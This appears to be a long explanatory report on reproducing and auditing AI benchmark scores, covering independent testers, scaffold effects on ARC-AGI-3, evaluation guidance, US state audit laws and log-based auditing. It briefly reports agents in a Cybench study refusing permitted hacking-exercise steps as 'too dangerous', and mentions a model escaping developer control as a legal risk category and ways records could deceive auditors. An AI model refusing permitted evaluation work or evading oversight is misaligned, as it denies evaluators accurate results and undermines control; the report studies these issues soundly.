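Scores could still be reproduced. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes checking its own set-up for the benchmark by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own coding agent. This was a sensible way to check that CAIS had copied the method correctly.

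### One tester for every launch

A 2026 proposal would have independent testers, rather than developers, run all launch benchmarks. At least a week before release, a company would give a tester access to the model and name the benchmarks it wanted. The tester would run them by its standard method and commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day, whatever they were. Ideally there would be several non-profit testers, each specialising in a field such as coding or biosecurity. Companies, governments and donors would fund them, but no tester would depend on any single funder or have a company on its board.

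Besides making task counts match, third-party testing would stop a company from trying several set-ups and publishing only the best result. A company could also give the tester a private benchmark, and the tester could run other companies' models on it without revealing the questions. As a stopgap, developers could agree on shared methods, re-run old models alongside new ones, and publish the results in a joint report.

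Supporters compare this to car safety. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. The tests have changed many times since, and Euro NCAP marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Epoch AI similarly uses version numbers. When it upgraded its scaffold and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models scored much higher, so it re-ran the most important ones and removed the older results from its default chart.

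The plan has gaps, and its supporters admit some of them. The tester has to know that the model it receives is the one customers will get, which is hard to verify. Companies have little reason to volunteer while vague scores benefit them all, so the plan relies on one company volunteering first to look transparent, or on large customers refusing to buy untested models. An independent tester running SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would also have used the same 82 faulty tasks as everyone else. Specialist testers might have found the faults sooner, but only if someone paid them to inspect the tasks as well as run them.

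### The case for a model's own scaffold

The main objection to a uniform method is that it may not suit every model equally. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The strongest evidence for this objection is more recent and comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games.

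ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, gave every model the same basic scaffold. After each move, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and short notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old history, used compaction, in which the model summarises its history and continues. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

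OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so it can fairly claim that the basic scaffold tested a setup no customer would use. Its advice that people comparing models should rely on tests with these settings is less persuasive, because the settings are features of OpenAI's own service and other companies' models have their own.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on the benchmark. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, reports in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* that the agent's score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed when it removed all the advanced tools, leaving basic ones for running commands and for reading, writing and editing files. Verdent had reason to hope for the opposite result, which makes this one easier to believe. A tester could therefore probably give all recent models the same simple tools on SWE-bench Verified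 without making the comparison much less fair. SWE-bench already publishes a "Bash Only" comparison of this kind, in which models have just a command line.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it both ways and published both results the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two set-ups harnesses, although they do the work of a scaffold. With the Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant keeping its private reasoning and compacting long histories. The scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish:

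| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

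The gap between the two harnesses is far too large to be chance. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. The differences among the adapter scores are too small to rank the settings, because ten runs of one unchanged Sol agent on this benchmark varied by about four points. The 99.9% is the best of six results. The score at maximum effort was 98.6%, the same figure as in the embargoed draft OpenAI gave journalists, so the higher figure in the later announcement probably came from switching to a different row of results.

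ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the features built for it. News coverage soon spread a comparison that mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage and corrected it. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't comparable either, because it comes from the public games.

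ARC Prize's solution makes the dispute over uniform methods much less important. An outside body can run both a standard method and the developer's preferred one, label both, and let readers choose the number that fits their question. ARC Prize now plans to do this for every model on its leaderboard, and its testing code is open. ARC Prize presumably had access to Astra before the launch, as the 2026 proposal would require.

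Cost may limit how far others can copy it. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total for one model on one benchmark, with one published score per setting. A tester who repeated each run five times, to find out how much of a gap between scores is due to chance, would need about $1.8 million.

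## What official guidance and law require evaluators to record

ARC Prize voluntarily published both of its GPT-6 Astra results and the cost of each run. Since 2025, governments and standards bodies have begun to specify what evaluators should record, and a few have put some of it into law. The most detailed guidance is voluntary. The new US state laws bind companies or auditors, but they call for a review of documents and internal controls, and none requires anyone to rerun an evaluation.

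### The European duty

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help companies comply. One of its three chapters, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), deals with these extra duties, and the Commission notes that it therefore concerns only a small number of providers.

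Appendix 3 of that chapter requires a company's model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as the "X" in CyberMetric's prompt. External validity means the result carries over to real conditions.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show they comply with the Act by other suitable means. The same overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. With access to a model, the Commission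 could in principle repeat an evaluation itself.

The code also makes evaluations harder to repeat, because Appendix 3.2 asks companies to use methods that draw out a model's full abilities. A weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the code's examples of these methods: extra computing at test time, scaffolds, tools, further training and better prompts. Each of these changes the score, so a second team needs a record of all of them.

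RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the code, is organised around the same three qualities. RAND, a non-profit research institute, drew on practice in fields such as statistics, psychology and biology. It grouped its advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The suggestions have no legal force, but RAND wrote them partly for the companies subject to the European duty and the officials who judge those companies' evaluations.

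### A NIST draft and the document built on it

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), with comments open until 31 March. The draft describes its practices as voluntary. When announcing it, NIST said that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge.

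NIST does not appear to have published a later version. It has since issued two other drafts, one for a broader evaluation framework (comments closed in October 2026) and one with templates for public documentation of AI systems (comments closed in September 2026).

In a comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. For example, the two astronomy models in the first section had the same average score, but one varied more between runs than the other.

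Much of the draft's advice has reached a wider audience through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST (2026) reports that some of them met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations and reached a preliminary consensus. The Network published the result in July 2026 as *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The guide refers readers to AI 800-2 for detail on most topics, so parts of it depend on a draft that NIST may still change.

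### The records the Network asks for

The Network advises evaluators to keep:

- a version number for the evaluation, under a consistent scheme;
- the commit hash, a string that identifies one exact state of the code;
- the model's version and the provider that served it;
- the protocol settings, including prompt templates, inference settings such as temperature, and scoring rules;
- full logs of the model's work on the tasks, and of any second model that graded it;
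- a label on each log that gives the purpose of the run, for example debugging, tuning or final test.

The document warns that without the version, provider, commit and settings, people may be unable to interpret the logs or reproduce the results later. It also asks evaluators to build the code from interchangeable modules, so that someone can change the grader without changing the prompts. Evaluators are also asked to keep documentation of the evaluation's purpose, structure and known limits with the code.

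The suggested version numbers look like "Evaluation_v1.0.0". The first digit changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. This is standard in software, but it can mislead readers of scores, because a bug fix may change a score more than a redesign does. For example, METR's correction to its curve fit shortened its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 17%. Evaluators should probably also state whether scores from two versions are comparable, as Epoch AI does by re-running its most important models.

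The commit hash also may not identify which library versions were used. In the HELM re-run, a new version of the pandas library alone changed every entity-matching question. If the benchmark code records no library versions, two runs of the same commit can differ in this way yet have identical entries for every item on the Network's list. The document doesn't mention outside libraries or hardware.

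The Network's advice on logs is stronger. It calls summary statistics insufficient on their own, though many evaluators keep only a summary. The judge model's log is particularly useful because providers retire these models. Logs from MentalChat16K's retired judges would at least have shown how they marked each reply. The document doesn't specify how long to keep the logs or whether to publish them.

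For comparisons between models, it distinguishes grading from prompts and settings. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but should stay fixed if the aim is to compare models under the same conditions. ARC Prize's two harnesses for Astra fit this distinction well.

### Separate questions for tuning and for the final score

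Evaluators often try several prompts before settling on one. If they choose the prompt that does best on the same questions they use for the final score, part of that score is luck. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts on the 200-question astronomy test, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the highest score will be about six points too high on average.

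The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Reading replies by hand and finding faults |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The reported score, after tuning ends |

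Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while they tune, and should record how they assigned the items. They should also record every setting they tried, how it affected the results and why they dropped it. An outsider could then tell whether a reported result came from a single attempt or was the best of twenty.

The split makes the final score less precise. Scoring on 20% of the astronomy questions leaves 40 items, which raises the standard error of a 71% result from 3.2 points to 7.2. The 95% interval widens from about ±6 points to ±14, too wide to separate most competing models. A footnote describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and explains that the number of items matters more than the share, so an evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on far fewer items.

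The Network also advises evaluators to use the exploratory set to check that their results broadly match published ones, because providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state. Five questions are too few for this check. A model that is working properly and gets 71% of questions right would miss three or more of the five about 15% of the time, while a degraded model that gets only 50% right would still answer three or more correctly half the time. The tuning set is large enough for this check.

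The document also asks for several trials per item, a measure of uncertainty with each result, and a comparison of the automatic grader with human judgement on a representative sample. It does not specify how much the scores from two runs may differ. The glossary calls preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods and goals before they collect data, best practice, but the main text never mentions it. An auditor who follows the steps could therefore decide what counts as a match after seeing both scores.

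### Tests the guide leaves out

The Network limits its guide to automated tests of models. It excludes:

- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps;
- tests of a model's safeguards against misuse;
- assessments that depend on expert judgement;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task;
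- open-world evaluations, a newer type.

It also doesn't cover designing new benchmarks or interpreting results. For agents, it says that many of its practices still apply and refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR.

These are large exclusions. METR's time horizons, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 all test agents, and an agent's score depends on more unrecorded choices than a multiple-choice score does. The exclusions also cover much of what the new laws are about. The catastrophic risks that Illinois defines include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control. A company would use agentic or propensity evaluations to investigate either risk.

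### Laws that call for a review

Illinois enacted the first American law requiring independent audits of advanced AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the House passed the Senate's text unamended, by 110 votes to none.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. From 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year.

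Two California laws followed on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates the auditors, and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a state designation for expert bodies called independent verification organisations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
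| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, each year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules, and internal controls | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system, by methods the organisation proposes |
| Must the auditor re-run or re-score an evaluation? | No | No | No |
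| Records | Developer keeps the full audit report while the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Auditor keeps the evidence for its results for at least 10 years | Organisation reports its methods to the state each year |
| Start | 2028 | 2029 | State publishes criteria by 2028 |

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the Illinois act the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. That still seems to be true, since neither California law requires companies to hire an auditor. DLA Piper adds that a federal discussion draft raises the possibility of independent audits.

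A review of this kind can miss a wrong score. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model on a hacking benchmark and delay any model that scores above 50%. A new model scores 0.3% because the server rejects every request, as happened to GPT-5.4 on SecEval in the audit by Berriche and colleagues. If the developer ran the test, applied its threshold and published a summary, an Illinois auditor who checks those steps could truthfully report that the developer had complied, although the repaired pipeline might give a score of 81%.

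An auditor might reasonably ask whether the score was right, because the Illinois General Assembly forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk in the same section whose requirements the auditor has to check. But the section exempts statements a developer makes reasonably and in good faith, and a developer that overlooked 2,189 error messages might well qualify.

Auditors may also lack the means to reproduce results. They have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which seems to include evaluation logs, though the section doesn't name them. The developer can require auditors to read these materials only on its premises and can forbid them to take notes or make copies. An auditor could still re-score stored answers on the developer's machines, but might have to leave the results behind.

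California's rule on evidence is stricter, at least on paper. Under AB 1405, an auditor has to give the client any documents needed to show the basis of its results and list the limits of the audit, including material gaps in access. If checking the logs was part of the job and the auditor never saw them, it would have to disclose that. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois requires developers to publish their audit reports with redactions, but as DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

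These laws could still come to expect re-running, because they refer to outside standards. Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California expects them to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. If re-scoring a sample of answers became normal practice among auditors, an auditor who skipped it would find it harder to claim compliance with either law.

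### The statistics standard beside the AI guidance

British statisticians set minimum standards for reproducible code years before governments began to advise AI evaluators. None of the 27 entries in the Network's bibliography is from a statistics office. The comparison below draws directly on both sets of documents. Its first column combines the Analysis Function's cross-government minimum with the stricter one that the Office for National Statistics sets for its own analysts.

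| Practice | British official statistics | Network guide for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Minimum | Version numbers, and the commit for each run |
| Review of the code by a second person | Minimum | Not asked for |
| Publishing the code | Minimum across government, with exceptions | Not asked for |
| Documentation kept with the code | Minimum | Yes |
| Outside software libraries | Document them (Office for National Statistics) | Not mentioned |
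| Tests of the code | Minimum, manual or automated (Office for National Statistics) | Small trial runs before the full one |
| Logs of each run | Further practice | Every input and output, and the grader's verdicts |
| Checks on input data | Further practice | Inspect items by hand where possible |
| Model version, provider and settings | No equivalent | Yes |
| Several trials and a measure of chance | No equivalent | Yes |
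| Separate data for tuning and final result | No equivalent | Yes |
| Record of discarded settings | No equivalent, though version control may keep some | Yes |

The Office for National Statistics' *RAP minimum standards* call an analysis reproducible if it always produces the same output from the same data. A program that adds up crime reports can meet that definition, so there is little need for repeated trials, which explains most of the blanks in the statistics column. A hosted language model often can't meet it, even at temperature zero, so an evaluator has to measure the variation and record which provider supplied the replies.

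Some statisticians also face the tuning problem. An analyst who tries five ways of adjusting for missing data and publishes one has made the same kind of choice as an evaluator who tries five prompts and reports one. Version control preserves the rejected attempts only if the analyst saved each one, and the minimum standards don't require a note of why they failed.

The blanks in the AI column are harder to justify, because code review, tests and a list of software libraries work as well for evaluation code as for statistics. The cases in earlier sections suggest they would help. A test with one rejected request could have caught the SecEval fault, and a list of libraries would have led directly to pandas.

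The case for not requiring publication is stronger, because complete logs would reveal the private tasks of METR and others. The Analysis Function's exception for confidential content suggests a compromise in which an evaluator could publish the scoring program and settings but share the questions and logs only with auditors.

### Cost, paperwork and age

Small evaluators should be able to afford most of these records, because a harness such as Inspect writes the logs automatically, but repeated trials, human checks on the grader and reading transcripts cost money. The Network acknowledges that many third-party evaluators have few resources. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which items such evaluators should put first.

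Evaluators could sensibly start by recording the logs and the exact model version, since nobody can recover them after a provider retires the model. Human checks can also take less work than they seem to. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, reviewers examined 200 of 486,620 automatic verdicts, which was enough to show that the grader rarely erred. To keep the work manageable, the Office for National Statistics gives projects time to comply and asks teams that fall short for a prioritised, achievable plan. The AI guidance has no such provision and could easily adopt one.

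California's rules may burden small auditors more than the Network's advice does, because the rules are compulsory. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, pay a fee and keep evidence for ten years. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. This could favour accountancy firms, which know how to examine controls, over small technical groups that know how to re-run a benchmark.

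Another worry is that companies will keep records only for show. There is already some evidence of this, or at least of records that nobody checked. CyberMetric's paper reports a temperature that its script never sets, and a record naming the wrong developer passed validation in Every Eval Ever. In Illinois, the developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, so it can make its audit easier by committing to less.

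Auditors could guard against this with little effort by re-scoring a random sample of stored answers. If the pipeline marked 10% of answers wrongly, a sample of 50 would contain at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If it marked 2% wrongly, the figure would drop to 64%, so the method is much less reliable for finding small faults. It needs no access to the model, but it relies on the logs being genuine.

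Standards also go out of date. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Most governments take longer than that to revise a document. The European code tries to avoid this problem by tying its requirements to the state of the art. According to the European Commission, a company will often have to use methods at least that advanced, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This rule is less likely to go out of date, but it gives a company little help in deciding what to record today. SB 813 instead requires California's Government Operations Agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and industry standards change.

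Record-keeping advice probably stays useful longer than advice about benchmarks. The details of the British standards have changed since the first pipeline in 2017, but that pipeline already used version control, code review and stored copies of its software packages. An evaluator who saves the model version, the code and every reply today will give a later auditor what they need to re-score the result, even if the benchmark is no longer used.

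## Auditing companies whose models outsiders cannot run freely

An auditor can re-score a result from stored logs only if the company shares them. When a model runs only on the company's servers, the company also decides who may test it, which version they test and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the access outside examiners would need and reports that most now get the same access as any customer. Those with early access rarely have it more than a few weeks before launch.

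### What an outsider cannot reach

A large developer has many versions of its models. Some are research models for internal use, some are previews for business partners, and some lack the usual refusals so that testers can find out the worst a model could do. The version behind a published score may never be released to customers. Customers also use the model through filters, a system prompt written by the company, and software that routes some requests to other models. The company can change any of these without changing the model. An outsider who tests the public service may therefore be testing a different system from the one described in the system card.

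The test items may also be secret, as most of METR's are. In biosecurity, even the answer key can be too dangerous to publish. And when an agent's score depends on an internal scaffold, outsiders cannot reproduce the set-up.

Hosted access also causes practical problems. Brundage and colleagues describe providers swapping in a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded, faults that appear only hours into a test, and model updates that invalidate earlier results partway through an evaluation.

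### What a re-run costs

Published costs vary enormously, even for one benchmark, because models differ in price and scaffolds differ in how much text they make a model write. Most of these figures come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the last row comes from ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
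| GAIA | One agent on all its assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 repair tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent on 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | One model at one setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |

*EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running a recent model once on the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that some models cost thousands to run on it. *The Price of Progress* argues that such costs are prohibitive for independent and academic benchmarking.

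Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project that tests agents in a standard way, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. The average cost for one model is much lower, at roughly $4,400 for a single pass through all nine benchmarks and $36,000 for eight. A university group might not be able to pay that, but a company paying for an audit probably could.

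### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor still takes on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | What happens to the company's own evaluations | Feasible |
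|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Replies, reasoning and token probabilities from several versions; a few internal documents | Auditor runs its own tests and takes the company's statements largely at face value | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews | Auditor re-runs a sample | Early to mid-2026 |
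| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, detailed logs, any decision | Auditor monitors models and decisions continuously | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several independent teams verify the records and the hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

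The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assume heavy investment. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for checking whether a published score is right. An AAL-1 auditor may find that a model can't help with a cyberattack without checking the company's own hacking score. An AAL-2 auditor should be able to report that it reproduced the company's evaluations, though it still assumes that its sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

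The paper describes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities of its next tokens. White-box access includes the weights. The paper describes its lowest level, AAL-1, as black-box, but somewhat inconsistently lists reasoning and probabilities among the things the auditor gets. By that list, even AAL-1 requires more access than most evaluators have today, since the paper says elsewhere that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive a model's reasoning.

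At HAL's average prices, eight passes through its nine benchmarks would add about 12% to the cost of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. Computing costs matter more for the most expensive benchmarks, since ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit. Otherwise, an auditor is more likely to run short of time and access than of money for computing. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in more audits, though they say auditors should move away from being paid by the companies they examine.

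According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often mention third-party testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Google DeepMind often refers to outside assessors without naming them. Each company negotiates its own confidential contracts, which determine what assessors can examine and publish. The paper supports these claims with examples and earlier studies but doesn't count cards, so it is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. It does cite analyses that found reporting had worsened over time.

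### One evaluation, part by part

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a recent evaluation of five AI systems including GPT-6 Astra, is at the open end of the range. The systems try to settle 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. They have to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra settled two of the 68 problems (3%).

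Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* links to the problems and all the code. How much a reader can check depends on the part of the result:

| Part of the result | What a reader can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, harness and budget | Inspect and re-run | All are public |
| A problem marked as solved | Re-score, given the proof | Lean checks the proof without a human or model grader |
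| A problem marked as unsolved | Re-score with the log, or else re-run | A missing proof could also mean a crash or a fault in the harness |
| One attempt per problem | Trust | Epoch AI lists its extra attempts separately, but readers can't see a run it chose to leave out |
| Which weights replied | Trust | The model runs on OpenAI's servers |
| Choice of problems | Judge | Bloom picked them from 652 for interest and difficulty |

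A complete re-run would cost up to $20,400 per model (68 × $300). It would also measure something slightly different each month because, as Epoch AI notes, published solutions may enter the training data of later models. An October 2026 release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI solved many of the problems. If a later model scored 40%, that would not show that the original 3% was wrong.

Most evaluations of unreleased models are far less open. If a company gives an outside group two weeks with a version it never releases, and the group uses private test items, readers have to take every reported result on trust. An auditor with access to the company's records can check more than readers can.

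### Working from the logs

A program can re-score a model's replies at almost no cost if the log includes them. The archive of *REGATTA* (2026), a framework for testing business agents, contains 5,400 test scenarios and thousands of verdicts, from which anyone can recompute 2,835 of the original figures. But the team did not keep the agents' original responses, so nobody can grade them again with a better judge.

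*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) asks for records of everything the agent received before it started, every step it took, and the final submission with its grading. It says missing context is the most common obstacle to using logs.

Re-scoring can exactly reproduce a misleading score, so an auditor also has to read what the agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this at scale. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, and one at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question to signs that software can look for, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program, often a language model, that searches logs for a pattern.

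The team illustrates the steps with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The team ran each exercise ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the team read transcripts of some failed attempts and found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these, because models refuse in many ways. The team then had a language model classify each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal.

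A refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. An auditor checking whether a model is dangerous needs to tell them apart, because a model that refused may be quite capable of succeeding. Dubois and colleagues concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results. They suggest rerunning the refused exercises but report no corrected score.

The scanner's labels matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time across the four categories, but two problems make this validation less convincing. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but reports this result for Sonnet 4. The team also rewrote the definition of indirect refusal after the first comparison, then checked the scanner against the same validation set, so any improvement could partly reflect a definition fitted to those transcripts. The international guide for evaluators warns about this tuning mistake. An auditor should hold back some transcripts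 for a final check.

HAL's logs revealed leaked data in one scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and HAL removed the scaffold in December 2025. On two other benchmarks, the logs showed that the test environment had produced errors in about 40% of runs.

Some events can be studied only from records. METR's August 2026 inquiry into how OpenAI's agents behaved during a July security incident relied on records because nobody could repeat the incident.

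Companies have a reasonable argument against making all their logs public. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, accepts that pressure to disclose may discourage a firm from examining itself rigorously. Giving auditors confidential access avoids most of this problem. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a separate team reads the other side's secrets in an isolated room and takes no part in decisions they could influence. NTIA still wants auditors to disclose their scope and method, which a company can usually allow without exposing any logs.

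### How many items to check

A person has to make some checks, such as whether an automatic grader marked a long answer correctly. The auditor then needs a sample. If a share *e* of the marks is wrong, a randomly chosen item is correctly marked with probability 1 − *e*, and all *n* items in a sample are correctly marked with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To keep the chance of missing every error to 5% or less, the auditor needs

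*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*)

For small error rates, this is about 3/*e*.

| Share of marks that are wrong | Items for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Items for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The result also limits how wrong the score can be. If an auditor checks 299 random items and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the marks are wrong. If so, the score on a test with right-or-wrong answers is off by less than one percentage point.

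These numbers are for a very large test. On a 500-item benchmark with 2% of marks wrong (ten items), an auditor needs to check 129 items instead of 149, because it never draws the same item twice. Sampling reduces the work less on small benchmarks. If two of PaperBench's 20 results were wrong, an auditor would have to check 16 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. Re-running the agent on those 16 would save only about $1,900 of the $9,500 that re-running all 20 would cost. For a benchmark with few, expensive tasks, it makes more sense to read every log.

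The auditor should draw the sample itself, after the company has handed over a fixed copy of the logs. Otherwise the company could alter the items it expects the auditor to examine. The sample should include some items of each type, because errors come in clusters, as when a broken tool spoils every task that needs it.

Re-running a sample on the model needs a different test because, by chance, a model will fail some tasks it passed before. Suppose an auditor re-runs 100 tasks, and 12 that passed in the company's log now fail while 3 that failed now pass. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 differences would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time, so this one deserves investigation. A company that ran the test several times and published its best run would produce this pattern, since some of the lucky passes would not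 recur.

Benchmark designers have also found small sets of items that rank models almost as well as the full test. Hugging Face reports that using these sets can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 on simple question-and-answer benchmarks, but only by 2 to 3.5 on agent benchmarks. The sets are meant for comparing models, and public ones are a poor choice for an audit because a company could prepare for them, a weakness that a random sample doesn't have.

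### Watching a run and testing the pipeline

If the company won't let an auditor run the model, the auditor can watch the company's staff run the test. Beforehand, they agree on the code, the test items, the number of trials and how close the results must be to count as a match. The auditor checks that the staff start the agreed version of the code. When the run ends, the auditor takes a hash of the log, a short string that can be used to detect any later edit.

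Watching the test runs prevents a company from choosing the best of several on the day, though staff could still have practised beforehand. Watching also does not show that the tested model is the one customers use. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop a statistical signature of the model's behaviour and compare it with the public service. Any extra filters would make the public service behave differently, so the auditor would need to compare the two with the filters off.

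The auditor can also test the company's pipeline on a model that anyone can download. If the pipeline scores that model at 40% on a benchmark where several independent teams measured 70%, its scores for the company's secret model are probably wrong too.

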